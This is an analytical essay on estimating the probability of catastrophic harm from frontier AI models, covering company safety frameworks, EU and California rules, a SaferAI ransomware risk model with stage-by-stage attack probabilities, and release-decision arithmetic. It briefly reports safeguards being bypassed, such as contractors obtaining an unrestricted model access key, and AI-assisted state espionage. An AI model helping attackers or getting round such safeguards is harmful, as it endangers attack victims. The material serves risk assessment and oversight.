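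Collman and colleagues want a process for estimating risk before and after safeguards, including the chance that a company has overlooked a danger or failed to detect an ability. They don't insist on fixed numbers in the framework itself, since estimates should change as knowledge improves. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that "the risk is below X%" would be a valid reason to leave a danger out, but a lack of understanding is not.

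They expect the objection that people would dispute any number a company gave, and answer that the purpose of giving a number is largely to let people dispute it. A phrase such as "very low" gives critics much less to dispute.

Their demand is hardest to meet for dangers nobody has thought of. Suppose a company estimates a total risk of 0.3% from the scenarios it has modelled. If it guesses that unknown scenarios add another 0.3%, the total is 0.6%, but half of that figure is based on almost no evidence. Leaving out the guess would be worse, because readers would take 0.3% for the whole risk when it is closer to a minimum.

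Collman and colleagues also expect honest estimates to show that the risks are unacceptable, and they think this is why companies avoid publishing them. A company that believes its risks are small has a reason to publish, at least if it can defend its estimates. Companies would still be under pressure to produce low estimates. Publishing the assumptions would help outsiders detect the effects of that pressure, though some details about attacks and safeguards would have to stay private.

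Collman and colleagues say a company should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. The main difference is that Koessler and colleagues wouldn't yet base such a decision on an estimate alone. With hundredfold uncertainty in the estimate, a strict rule could stop a safe project or approve a dangerous one, so their caution is reasonable for now, but it doesn't justify keeping the estimate secret.

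### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California requires companies to state an acceptable probability of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what models can do. At least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Companies can choose whether to add estimates of risk.

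On a plain reading, xAI's two old cut-offs wouldn't have met the code's requirement on their own, because they measured refusals and honesty, which the code treats as an optional addition to capabilities. The tiers in xAI's current framework may meet it, but the public can't tell without seeing them. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which may receive more detail than the public.

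California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the thresholds don't have to be numerical. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no numerical probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Companies using the same severity limits could therefore differ a thousandfold on what probability counts as material.

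The penalties may discourage companies from setting precise limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions, a regulator can show that the model answered 1 in 15, whereas a promise to use "overall judgment" is much harder to break. A legal limit that applied to every developer would remove this advantage of vagueness, but regulators would have to check the estimates behind each claim of compliance.

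## Estimating the probability of harm from an AI model

A regulator who wanted to check a company's risk estimate would need to see how the company reached it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that borrows from nuclear power and finance. The team works at SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' frameworks. The method has six steps:

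1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate the risk when attackers have no useful AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each part of the scenario changes as AI scores higher.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They publish the starting figures for one of them, a ransomware attack on a medium-sized company, in enough detail for readers to follow the calculation.

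### A ransomware attack in numbers

The team describes each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method. Combining existing lists of each would give 560 scenarios. The team dropped unrealistic and near-identical ones, favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, and kept only those where they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing missile designs.

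In the ransomware scenario, about ten criminals with roughly $1 million attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copy the company's data and encrypt its systems. Then they demand money to unlock the systems and keep the data private. The yearly harm is

number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success.

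To count the groups, the team starts from an estimated 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that someone else develops. It assumes that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which the team rounds to ten. Less and more generous assumptions give between one and 40 groups.

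The team estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. A group would have enough staff time for about 150, the record of known criminals suggested 350, and a group that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The chance of success depends on ten steps. Each figure below is the chance of completing a step once the attackers have completed the earlier ones, without help from AI:

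| Step | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Staying in contact with infected machines | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 60–90% |
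| Getting paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the first nine steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt ends with encrypted systems. Including the last step gives a 1.9% chance of a ransom. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore encrypt the systems of about 128 companies a year and collect about 38 ransoms. At $100,000 each, roughly what the criminals in the scenario hope for, the ransoms come to $3.8 million, not counting the victims' recovery costs.

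### Asking experts what a test score means

The next step is to estimate how these figures change when the criminals have AI. The team uses two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies have paid people to find. For each part of the scenario, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a particular task and nothing harder, then estimate the new value. They repeat this for five tasks of increasing difficulty.

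Making these estimates takes a lot of work. In the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a reason. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online meeting and then made a second set.

An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how far such experts can disagree. The researchers invited 20 people who knew both AI and cybersecurity, from universities, think tanks, research labs and government. Eleven accepted, but some dropped out and two misread the question, so the figures for the hardest tasks come from five people.

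The experts considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large American company with targeted emails. They estimated the chance that the group would succeed in making malware with an AI model's help. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks. These are the final estimates of the five who answered every time:

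| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

On the hardest task, Group A estimated that AI would add 45 to 50 percentage points, and Group B estimated 13. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI model that can solve such hard problems would greatly help them. Group B thought that puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

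The question specified what the AI could do, so the experts disagreed only about how much that ability would help a criminal. As Murray and colleagues point out, more puzzles wouldn't settle that disagreement. A trial that measured uplift directly would be more useful.

The agreement within each group is less reassuring than it looks. On the fourth task, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after talking with colleagues whose estimates were 55% and 60%. The two members of Group B gave identical final estimates on each of the last three tasks. If the organisers had used only Group B, they might have concluded that experts agree AI adds little.

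### What the simulation adds

The last step of the method combines the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each part of the scenario from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

The simulation corrects an error in the simple calculation above, which used only the most likely values. The number of groups is most likely ten, but it could be 30 higher and at most nine lower, so the average is above ten. For quantities like this, the team uses a distribution with the average

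(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the ends of the published ranges are treated as the lowest and highest values, the averages are 13.5 groups and about 229 attempts per group each year. The total is about 3,100 attempts a year, about one and a half times the 2,000 in the simple calculation.

In each run, the computer also takes all its values from one expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of three factors and another thinks it will quadruple them. Their estimates of the total increase are eightfold and 64-fold, which average 36-fold. Averaging their estimates for each factor first would give a threefold increase per factor and a total of only 27-fold, because it leaves out the possibility that the more worried expert is right about all three.

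The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five kinds of security specialist. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

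In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk, most of all for amateur phishing. AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks increased it further, and GPT-6 Astra is probably closer to that level of ability. The team had chosen scenarios where they expected AI to help, which makes the increase in seven of nine less striking.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk went down. The simulated experts thought that AI at the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original ones. In the earlier example, replacing a range of one to 40 groups with one of eight to 12 would lower the average from 13.5 to ten, so risk would seem to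 fall by about a quarter even though the best guess was still ten.

The team recommends using the figures to compare options, such as which defences to strengthen first, but advises against basing decisions on the exact values. The team also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, so a company that wanted to estimate its residual risk would have to add a factor for the share of attackers who get past its safeguards.

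### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

A risk estimate should change when new evidence arrives, and a Bayesian network shows how to change it. The network is a diagram with a circle for each uncertain fact, an arrow from each fact to the ones that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each circle. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends these networks because they can combine test results, expert judgement and reports of real attacks, and uses phishing as its case study. Murray's team also builds its scenarios as Bayesian networks.

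A network with three circles is small enough to work through by hand. The figures here are invented. One circle stands for whether a new AI model gives phishers substantial help, and the company starts with a 20% chance that it does. An arrow leads from there to whether a phishing attack succeeds, which happens 6% of the time with such help and 2% without it. Before any testing, the chance that an attack succeeds is

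(0.2 × 6%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 2.8%.

A second arrow leads to the result of a test. Models that give substantial help get a high score 80% of the time, and other models get one 30% of the time. The new model scores high. Out of 1,000 models like it, 160 would be helpful and score high (20% × 80%), and 240 would score high without being helpful (80% × 30%). The chance that this one is helpful is therefore 160 in 400, or 40%. The chance of a successful attack rises to

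(0.4 × 6%) + (0.6 × 2%) = 3.6%.

The arrows matter more when evidence overlaps. Suppose the company runs a second test that uses the same puzzles in a different order and always gives the same result as the first. Someone who treated the second test as independent and equally accurate evidence would raise the chance that the model is helpful from 40% to 64%. A network with an arrow from the first test to the second would leave it at 40%. Anthropic gives four arguments against pervasive misalignment but doesn't say how they depend on one another.

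A network can also represent attackers who have more than one way to succeed. If they try both phishing, which has a 30% chance of working, and a software flaw, which has a 20% chance, and the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 30% + 20% − 6% = 44%. The 6% is the chance that both work, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

The hard part is finding the probabilities. A network will update a bad guess just as smoothly as a good one.

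### A coarser method from engineering

Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the ways a system could fail and estimate the probability of each. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt this method to AI. As Murray and colleagues describe the approach, an assessor starts from an AI model's capabilities, knowledge and access to search systematically for dangers. The assessor then traces how each danger could lead to harm, including any factors that help it spread, such as people deliberately exploiting the model.

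An engineer can trace these paths backward from a disaster to its causes, using a fault tree, or forward from an initial failure to its possible consequences, using an event tree.

To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Estimating three probabilities takes far less work than estimating ten separate steps, but the probability of misuse has to account for the number of attackers, their skill and how often they try.

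Wisakanto and colleagues have an assessor choose from broad bands of odds that span orders of magnitude, rather than give an exact figure. The assessor then combines the band with a level of severity to find one of ten risk levels. This last step uses a risk matrix, although its likelihood categories are defined by numbers.

The two methods also choose scenarios differently. Murray and colleagues think the systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of them, but a team that studies only nine is more likely to miss one that matters.

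### What happens to the three matrix flaws

A numerical estimate removes range compression from the result, because it distinguishes a yearly loss of $1 million from one of $1 billion even if a matrix would rate both "high". But the benchmarks in the SaferAI method bring back some of the compression. An AI model that can only just solve the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that is far more capable, much as every sufficiently dangerous model gets the label Critical. Harder benchmarks would postpone this problem until models could solve their hardest tasks too.

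Arithmetic with ordinal numbers is a problem here too. To use BountyBench, the team had to identify the hardest task that the best AI of the time could solve. They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The AI had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120, which is more than 113, so the team treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. By the same rule, an AI model that solved only the three hardest tasks would score 138 and count as able to solve just the 16 easiest. The team calls the procedure imperfect. It has the same fault as the score that ranked the leaking car above the leaking plane, because nobody knows how much harder task 41 is than task 14.

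Numbers do more to fix ambiguous likelihood words. A 1.9% chance that an attempt brings in a ransom means the same to every reader. So do the odds bands used by Wisakanto and colleagues, to within the width of a band. But the question experts are asked can still be ambiguous. In the malware workshop, people asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether an AI model that "can solve" a task does so once or consistently. The later methodology specifies that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

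Comparing expected harms directly avoids the rank reversals caused by the shape of a matrix. A matrix with odds bands can still produce them because its cells are still rectangular.

Poor estimates can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one AI model is three times as dangerous as another, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the estimates will rank the two models wrongly about 29% of the time. But the errors are often shared. If a company uses the same number of attackers for both models, a mistake in that number changes both estimates by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Shared errors are a good reason to trust a comparison between two models more than either estimate on its own.

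### Weak evidence behind the figures

Even for ransomware, one of the better-documented crimes, the evidence is limited. Criminals rarely report their failures, and many victims keep quiet. In the sources that Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom from LockBit attacks was about $53,000 in the United States between 2020 and 2023, about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. In a survey of companies with yearly revenue of $10–50 million, the average payment was $330,000. The highest of these figures is 66 times the lowest, and the scenario's $100,000 is a compromise between them.

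The figure of 350 attempts a year may also be too high. LockBit's 190 or so affiliates had more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three a year each. The team uses this, along with court cases against two individuals, to estimate three or four successes a year per person, and multiplies by ten for a ten-person group. But in the team's count of attackers, an affiliate can be a whole group. If a whole group has three or four successes a year, the estimate falls from 350 attempts to 35. The team didn't rely on this figure alone, but 35 is well below the bottom of their range.

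Averaging experts' estimates helps only if the experts make different mistakes. If nine experts' errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is about a third of one expert's. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, it is about three quarters. These experts read the same starting figures, so their errors may well be related. The errors of five specialists simulated by one AI model are probably even more closely related, and the simulated specialists disagreed with one another less than the human experts did.

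People also vary in how well they judge their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The team measured how closely each of its nine human experts followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

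Omitted scenarios are harder to correct for. The team favoured attacks that had happened before, so the method could miss an AI agent that attacks a new kind of target in a new way. Murray and colleagues argue that such attacks probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but the companies' frameworks exist mainly for unprecedented disasters.

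Rare extremes within a known scenario cause a similar problem. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. Someone who looked at 50 attacks would have a 61% chance of seeing no billion-dollar attacks, and would then estimate the average at $1 million. The team accepts that its method probably underestimates such risks and suggests estimating the extremes separately.

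Attackers also adapt, while the scenario has fixed steps. Clop, a criminal group once known for both stealing and encrypting data, now increasingly just steals it. If other groups also skipped encryption, the scenario would no longer describe their attacks. Success can also attract new attackers. If AI doubled the chance of success and the better returns increased the number of groups by half, the harm would triple. The experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of groups, but the simulation doesn't link that number to the chance of success. Defenders will adapt too, but the team leaves out most of their response, reasoning that attackers usually adopt new tools faster.

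### Ranges and checks against incidents

The usual reply to these criticisms is to report a range. A company could also do this for a rating such as "very low". In the ransomware scenario, one group making 75 attempts would collect one or two ransoms a year, and 40 groups making 500 attempts each would collect about 380. The team could therefore report "between one and 400, most likely about 40" instead of "38". This range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about the ten steps, but also too wide because the number of groups and the attempts per group are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

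Publishing the reasoning also lets outsiders find mistakes, such as treating a group as a person. Reviewers have to be willing to object. The SaferAI team tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they had asked him to review, along with the reasons for them. He challenged all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a field with more data than biological weapons.

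Comparing a risk model's predictions with real incidents is a tougher check. If the model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly damage stays the same, Murray and colleagues say the team should review its assumptions. A company that predicted a "significant" increase could more easily claim to have been right. But losses also change for other reasons. The average payment to LockBit fell by more than 80% between 2024 and 2025, after a police operation against the group. A fall like that could hide an increase caused by AI.

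The espionage result can already be checked this way. The simulated experts expected the AI of 2025 to slightly hinder a leading state's spies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recounts Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. The campaign shows that a capable group thought AI worth using, which the simulated experts' reasoning would not have led anyone to expect. It doesn't refute the estimate, because the estimate was for a different kind of attack and the group might have done as well without AI.

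Incident records are of very little use for checking probability estimates of the worst disasters. Twenty years without a particular kind of attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 14%. A company can't wait to see whether a disaster happens, but it can test some of the steps that would lead to one. If an estimate assumes that AI doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure, the company can test that assumption in a trial with a harmless organism.

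## What would change in a release decision

Estimating probabilities of harm takes a lot of work, so a company needs to know what it would do differently if it had them. It can find out by applying several release rules to the same model.

### One model under three rules

An imaginary company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is past a capability threshold. If the model is past it, the yearly probability that it leads to a catastrophe is 0.1% without added safeguards. If it isn't, the probability is 0.005%. The overall probability is

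(0.2 × 0.1%) + (0.8 × 0.005%) = 0.024% a year.

| Rule | Applied to this model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards if the model has probably crossed the threshold | A 20% chance is not "probably" | Release without added safeguards |
| Add safeguards unless the company can rule out a crossing | A 20% chance is too high to rule out | Add safeguards first |
| Keep the yearly probability of catastrophe below 0.01% | 0.024% is above the limit | Add safeguards first |

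Safeguards that remove 80% of the risk would reduce it to 0.0048%, so the company could release the model under the third rule.

The first rule does badly because it doesn't account for the size of the danger. Five sixths of the risk comes from the one-in-five chance that the model is past the threshold. The second rule gives the same answer as the limit, and OpenAI followed something like it with Astra, so a probability might not have changed what it did.

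The limit gives "rule out" a definite meaning. With these figures, the risk reaches 0.01% when the chance of a crossing is about 5.3%. A model with a 3% chance would have a risk of about 0.008% and could be released without added safeguards, although cautious staff might say they couldn't rule out a crossing. Under the limit, safeguards for the original model have to remove at least 58% of the risk, whereas the second rule doesn't specify how strong they must be.

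The limit is sometimes the strictest of the three. If the number of attackers triples, the risk from a model that is certainly below the threshold could rise from 0.005% to 0.015%, which exceeds the limit but doesn't affect either gate.

In practice, too, a capability threshold and a risk estimate can give different results. METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might have crossed the research threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous. A company with only a risk limit might therefore start preparing too late.

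### When the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten

Now suppose the estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low. The risk with safeguards could then be anywhere from 0.00048% to 0.048%. That range includes the 0.01% limit, so the developer can no longer use the calculation to decide whether to release the model.

The company also needs a rule for handling the uncertainty, and its decision depends on which rule it chooses. If it goes by its best guess of 0.0048%, it releases the model. But suppose there is a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of ten of that guess, and the distribution of possible values is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. There is then about a 30% chance that the true figure is over the limit. The average of the possible values is about 0.013%, because the high ones pull it up, so a company that goes by the average holds the model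 back.

The uncertainty can be much wider than this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 report estimated a 1–10% chance that a given group tries to develop a new biological weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would produce the range Anthropic cites, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade.

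That is roughly 0.0005% to 0.2% a year. A limit of 0.01% would be 20 times the bottom of the range and a twentieth of the top. Anthropic considers one in 50 a high estimate, but Mowshowitz would put the risk higher even without AI. He also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps.

Ziosi and colleagues mention a technique for situations like this, called robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Instead of looking for the best option under one forecast, they test each option against many plausible futures. For the imaginary model, a simple version looks like this:

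| Safeguards | Risk if the estimate is ten times too high | Risk at the best guess | Risk if the estimate is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.0024% | 0.024% | 0.24% |
| Remove 80% of the risk | 0.00048% | 0.0048% | 0.048% |
| Remove 96% of the risk | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0096% |

Only the last option stays under the limit in every column. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies should include such a safety margin to allow for later improvements in a model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out of their frameworks. If no available safeguards can remove 96% of the risk, the company has to restrict access, wait, or accept a substantial chance of exceeding its own limit.

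### What another test is worth

Probabilities also let a company estimate how much further testing is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and safeguards costing $8 billion a year, including lost legitimate use, would remove 80% of the risk. If the model is past the threshold, the safeguards prevent $80 billion of expected harm a year. If it isn't, they prevent only $4 billion, which is less than they cost.

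Without more information, the company should use the safeguards, because they cost $4 billion and prevent $19.2 billion in harm on average. A perfect test would let it drop them in the 80% of cases where the model is below the threshold, saving $3.2 billion on average. If each week of delay cost $200 million, the test would be worth waiting up to 16 weeks for.

A mediocre test, which flags 80% of models past the threshold and 40% of the others, would not be worth waiting for, because even after a negative result there would be about an 8% chance that the model was past the threshold, and the safeguards would still prevent nearly $10 billion of harm. If the safeguards cost only $1 billion, even the perfect test would be useless, because the safeguards would be worth having whether or not the model was past the threshold.

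If staff have only a capability threshold, they know that crossing it matters, but they can't judge whether it's worth delaying a release to find out if a model has crossed it. They may spend months settling a question whose answer wouldn't change the decision.

### Adding up several models

A company with ten models, each with a risk of 0.0048% a year, could have a total risk of 0.048%. Every model would pass a limit of 0.01%, but the company would be at nearly five times that level. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to specify whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. Anthropic's February report covered all the company's models, including those used only internally, but its ratings are in words, so they can't be added up.

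*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, suggests a "risk budget" that caps the risk from each component of an AI system. A company could likewise divide a budget among its models, such as by giving half to the most capable one and splitting the rest. Because the proposal treats risk as changing with the conditions of use, the company would have to keep checking the budget after release.

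Adding the models' risks together can overstate the total. If the same 50 groups want help with a weapon and any one of ten equally useful models will do, the tenth adds very little risk. The total is then closer to the 0.0048% for one model than to the 0.048% sum for all ten. Addition makes more sense where each model creates a separate risk, as when several AI systems could each sabotage a different organisation.

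A total would also let a company offset the risk of a new model by withdrawing an old one. Retiring an older model with weak protections could reduce risk more than strengthening its successor's safeguards. Safety engineers call this principle "globally at least equivalent": they can accept a new risk if they reduce risk elsewhere by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far the principle should apply to AI, and in particular whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model regardless of the total.

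### Judgements that remain

The company still has to estimate the 20%, and its only evidence is the tests it would use for a capability threshold. It also has to assume that its safeguards work as intended. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on contractor platforms for eleven months. Mowshowitz describes another incident in the August report, in which a few contractors obtained an access key that let them talk to Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low.

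Gaps like these can change the result. Suppose the safeguards stop 80% of the harm from attackers who face them, but half of the attackers find an unguarded route. The safeguards then remove only 40% of the total harm, which puts the risk over the limit, at 0.0144% instead of 0.0048%.

The calculation also doesn't show whether 0.01% is the right limit. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that limit allows an average of 100 deaths a year. The "sufficiently minimize" standard also allows some number of deaths, but it doesn't require anyone to state how many.

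### Marginal and absolute risk

The example so far has attributed the whole 0.024% to the new model. If attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, some of that risk would exist anyway, and the release's marginal risk would be smaller. Anthropic's February report contrasts marginal risk with "absolute" risk, the level the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic's current policy also uses "absolute" for the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards, which can be much smaller.

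Marginal risk matters because holding back a model does little good if attackers use another one instead. But every company can make this argument at once. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and either model alone would create a risk of 0.02% a year. Each company's marginal risk is close to zero, because attackers could switch to the other's model. The companies could remove all of the risk by both withdrawing their models, but neither can reduce it much alone.

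Anthropic's policy has moved towards the marginal view. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", whatever its competitors did. Under the current version, Anthropic may rely partly on marginal risk even when it judges the industry-wide risk high. It must then disclose how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

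These disclosures would make it harder for developers to use a comparison to obscure a model's risk, but they don't cap that risk, so the baseline can still gradually rise. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model may be 20% riskier than the best existing one, the permitted risk is about six times as high after ten releases and 38 times as high after 20. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth for this reason and calls comparing each open-weight release with the developer's previous one a "slippery slope".

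European transport regulation uses a stricter comparison. A new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the permitted risk can't rise from one system to the next. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas an AI model whose weights are public remains available after its successor is released. Total risk could therefore grow even if every new model were no riskier than the last.

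The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends comparing a model with existing tools, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also accepts that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. It therefore recommends fixed triggers for repeating the evaluation. Repeating it helps most when the developer can still act on the result, which is much harder once the weights are public.

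Some developers have written the comparison with rivals into their policies. Stelling and colleagues marked down Google DeepMind because its September 2025 framework let it justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors. For loss of control, even a comparison with a world without AI has no obvious baseline. Murray and colleagues can subtract the ransomware attacks that criminals would carry out without AI, but there is no past rate of AI systems escaping human control to subtract.

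Comparing a model with its rivals also assumes that the release doesn't change the rivals. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its work may speed up other developers, who can train on its models' outputs, learn from its methods, or attract more investment after its successes. If a release directly adds 0.001 percentage points of risk but also raises a rival's risk from 0.02% to 0.022%, its indirect effect is twice its direct one. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether faster development raises or lowers risk overall, and calls the problem a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

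### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

In February, Anthropic argued that it passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because, with risks low, continuing keeps the company in a position to do useful things. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in 28 days, safety methods that other developers could copy, and advice to policymakers.

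Anthropic counted only benefits beyond those the industry would provide without it. This is the right comparison for marginal risk, since weighing all the benefits of AI against only the risk that one company adds would favour release almost every time. But Anthropic didn't quantify the benefits or give probabilities for the risks, so readers can't tell how much the risks could rise before the company failed its own test. Anthropic expected its argument to depend more on the benefits if risks rose.

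The August figures for new biological weapons show how much could depend on the missing numbers. Anthropic noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thought a new weapon could be at least ten times as damaging. If the first figure is $200 billion, a probability between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade implies expected damage of $1 billion to $400 billion a year. If Anthropic's models were responsible for a tenth of that, their share would be $100 million to $40 billion. A yearly benefit of $10 billion would pass the test at the low end of that range and fail it badly at the high end.

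A company can also pass the test despite a bad release, because the test covers the whole company. Suppose a company's models bring $50 billion in benefits and $20 billion in expected harm, a net gain of $30 billion. One of the models accounts for $2 billion of the benefits and $15 billion of the harm. The company passes, but withdrawing that model would raise the net gain to $43 billion. Anthropic's policy does call for assessing each model covered by a report, though Anthropic expects to group similar ones.

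Anthropic reached the same conclusion again in August. Mowshowitz replied that the company "cannot be objective about this", although he sees both sides of the argument. Ziosi and colleagues object more generally that cost-benefit analysis works poorly where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, and where harms can't be priced. These are good reasons not to let a favourable balance override a limit on risk, but weaker reasons to avoid the analysis altogether. A company that releases a risky model has already weighed the benefits somehow, and a written calculation at least shows the company's assumptions.

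### Tiers with cut points from a risk model

A company doesn't have to choose between tiers and probabilities. Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk estimates to decide where thresholds go, and the imaginary model shows how this could work. The company keeps its limit of 0.01% and its estimate of 0.005% for models below the threshold. It then calculates how high the chance of a crossing can be before a model needs added safeguards:

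| Yearly risk if the model is past the threshold | Chance of a crossing at which safeguards become necessary |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.5% | 1% |

The company can settle these figures months before it has a model to release. When the model is ready, staff only have to judge how likely it is to have crossed the threshold, and they have less room to adjust the other assumptions under commercial pressure. But the cut point goes out of date. If a new kind of attack raises the risk in the second row to the level in the third, a company still using 5.3% will release models that need more protection.

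Some existing thresholds would fit into such a calculation more easily than others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports one sign of a dangerous cyber capability under the policy of Magic, which develops coding models: the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. An analyst can estimate how many more attacks a tenfold fall in cost would allow. If that many attacks would exceed the limit, Magic's threshold is too high. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to the right quantity but has no number.

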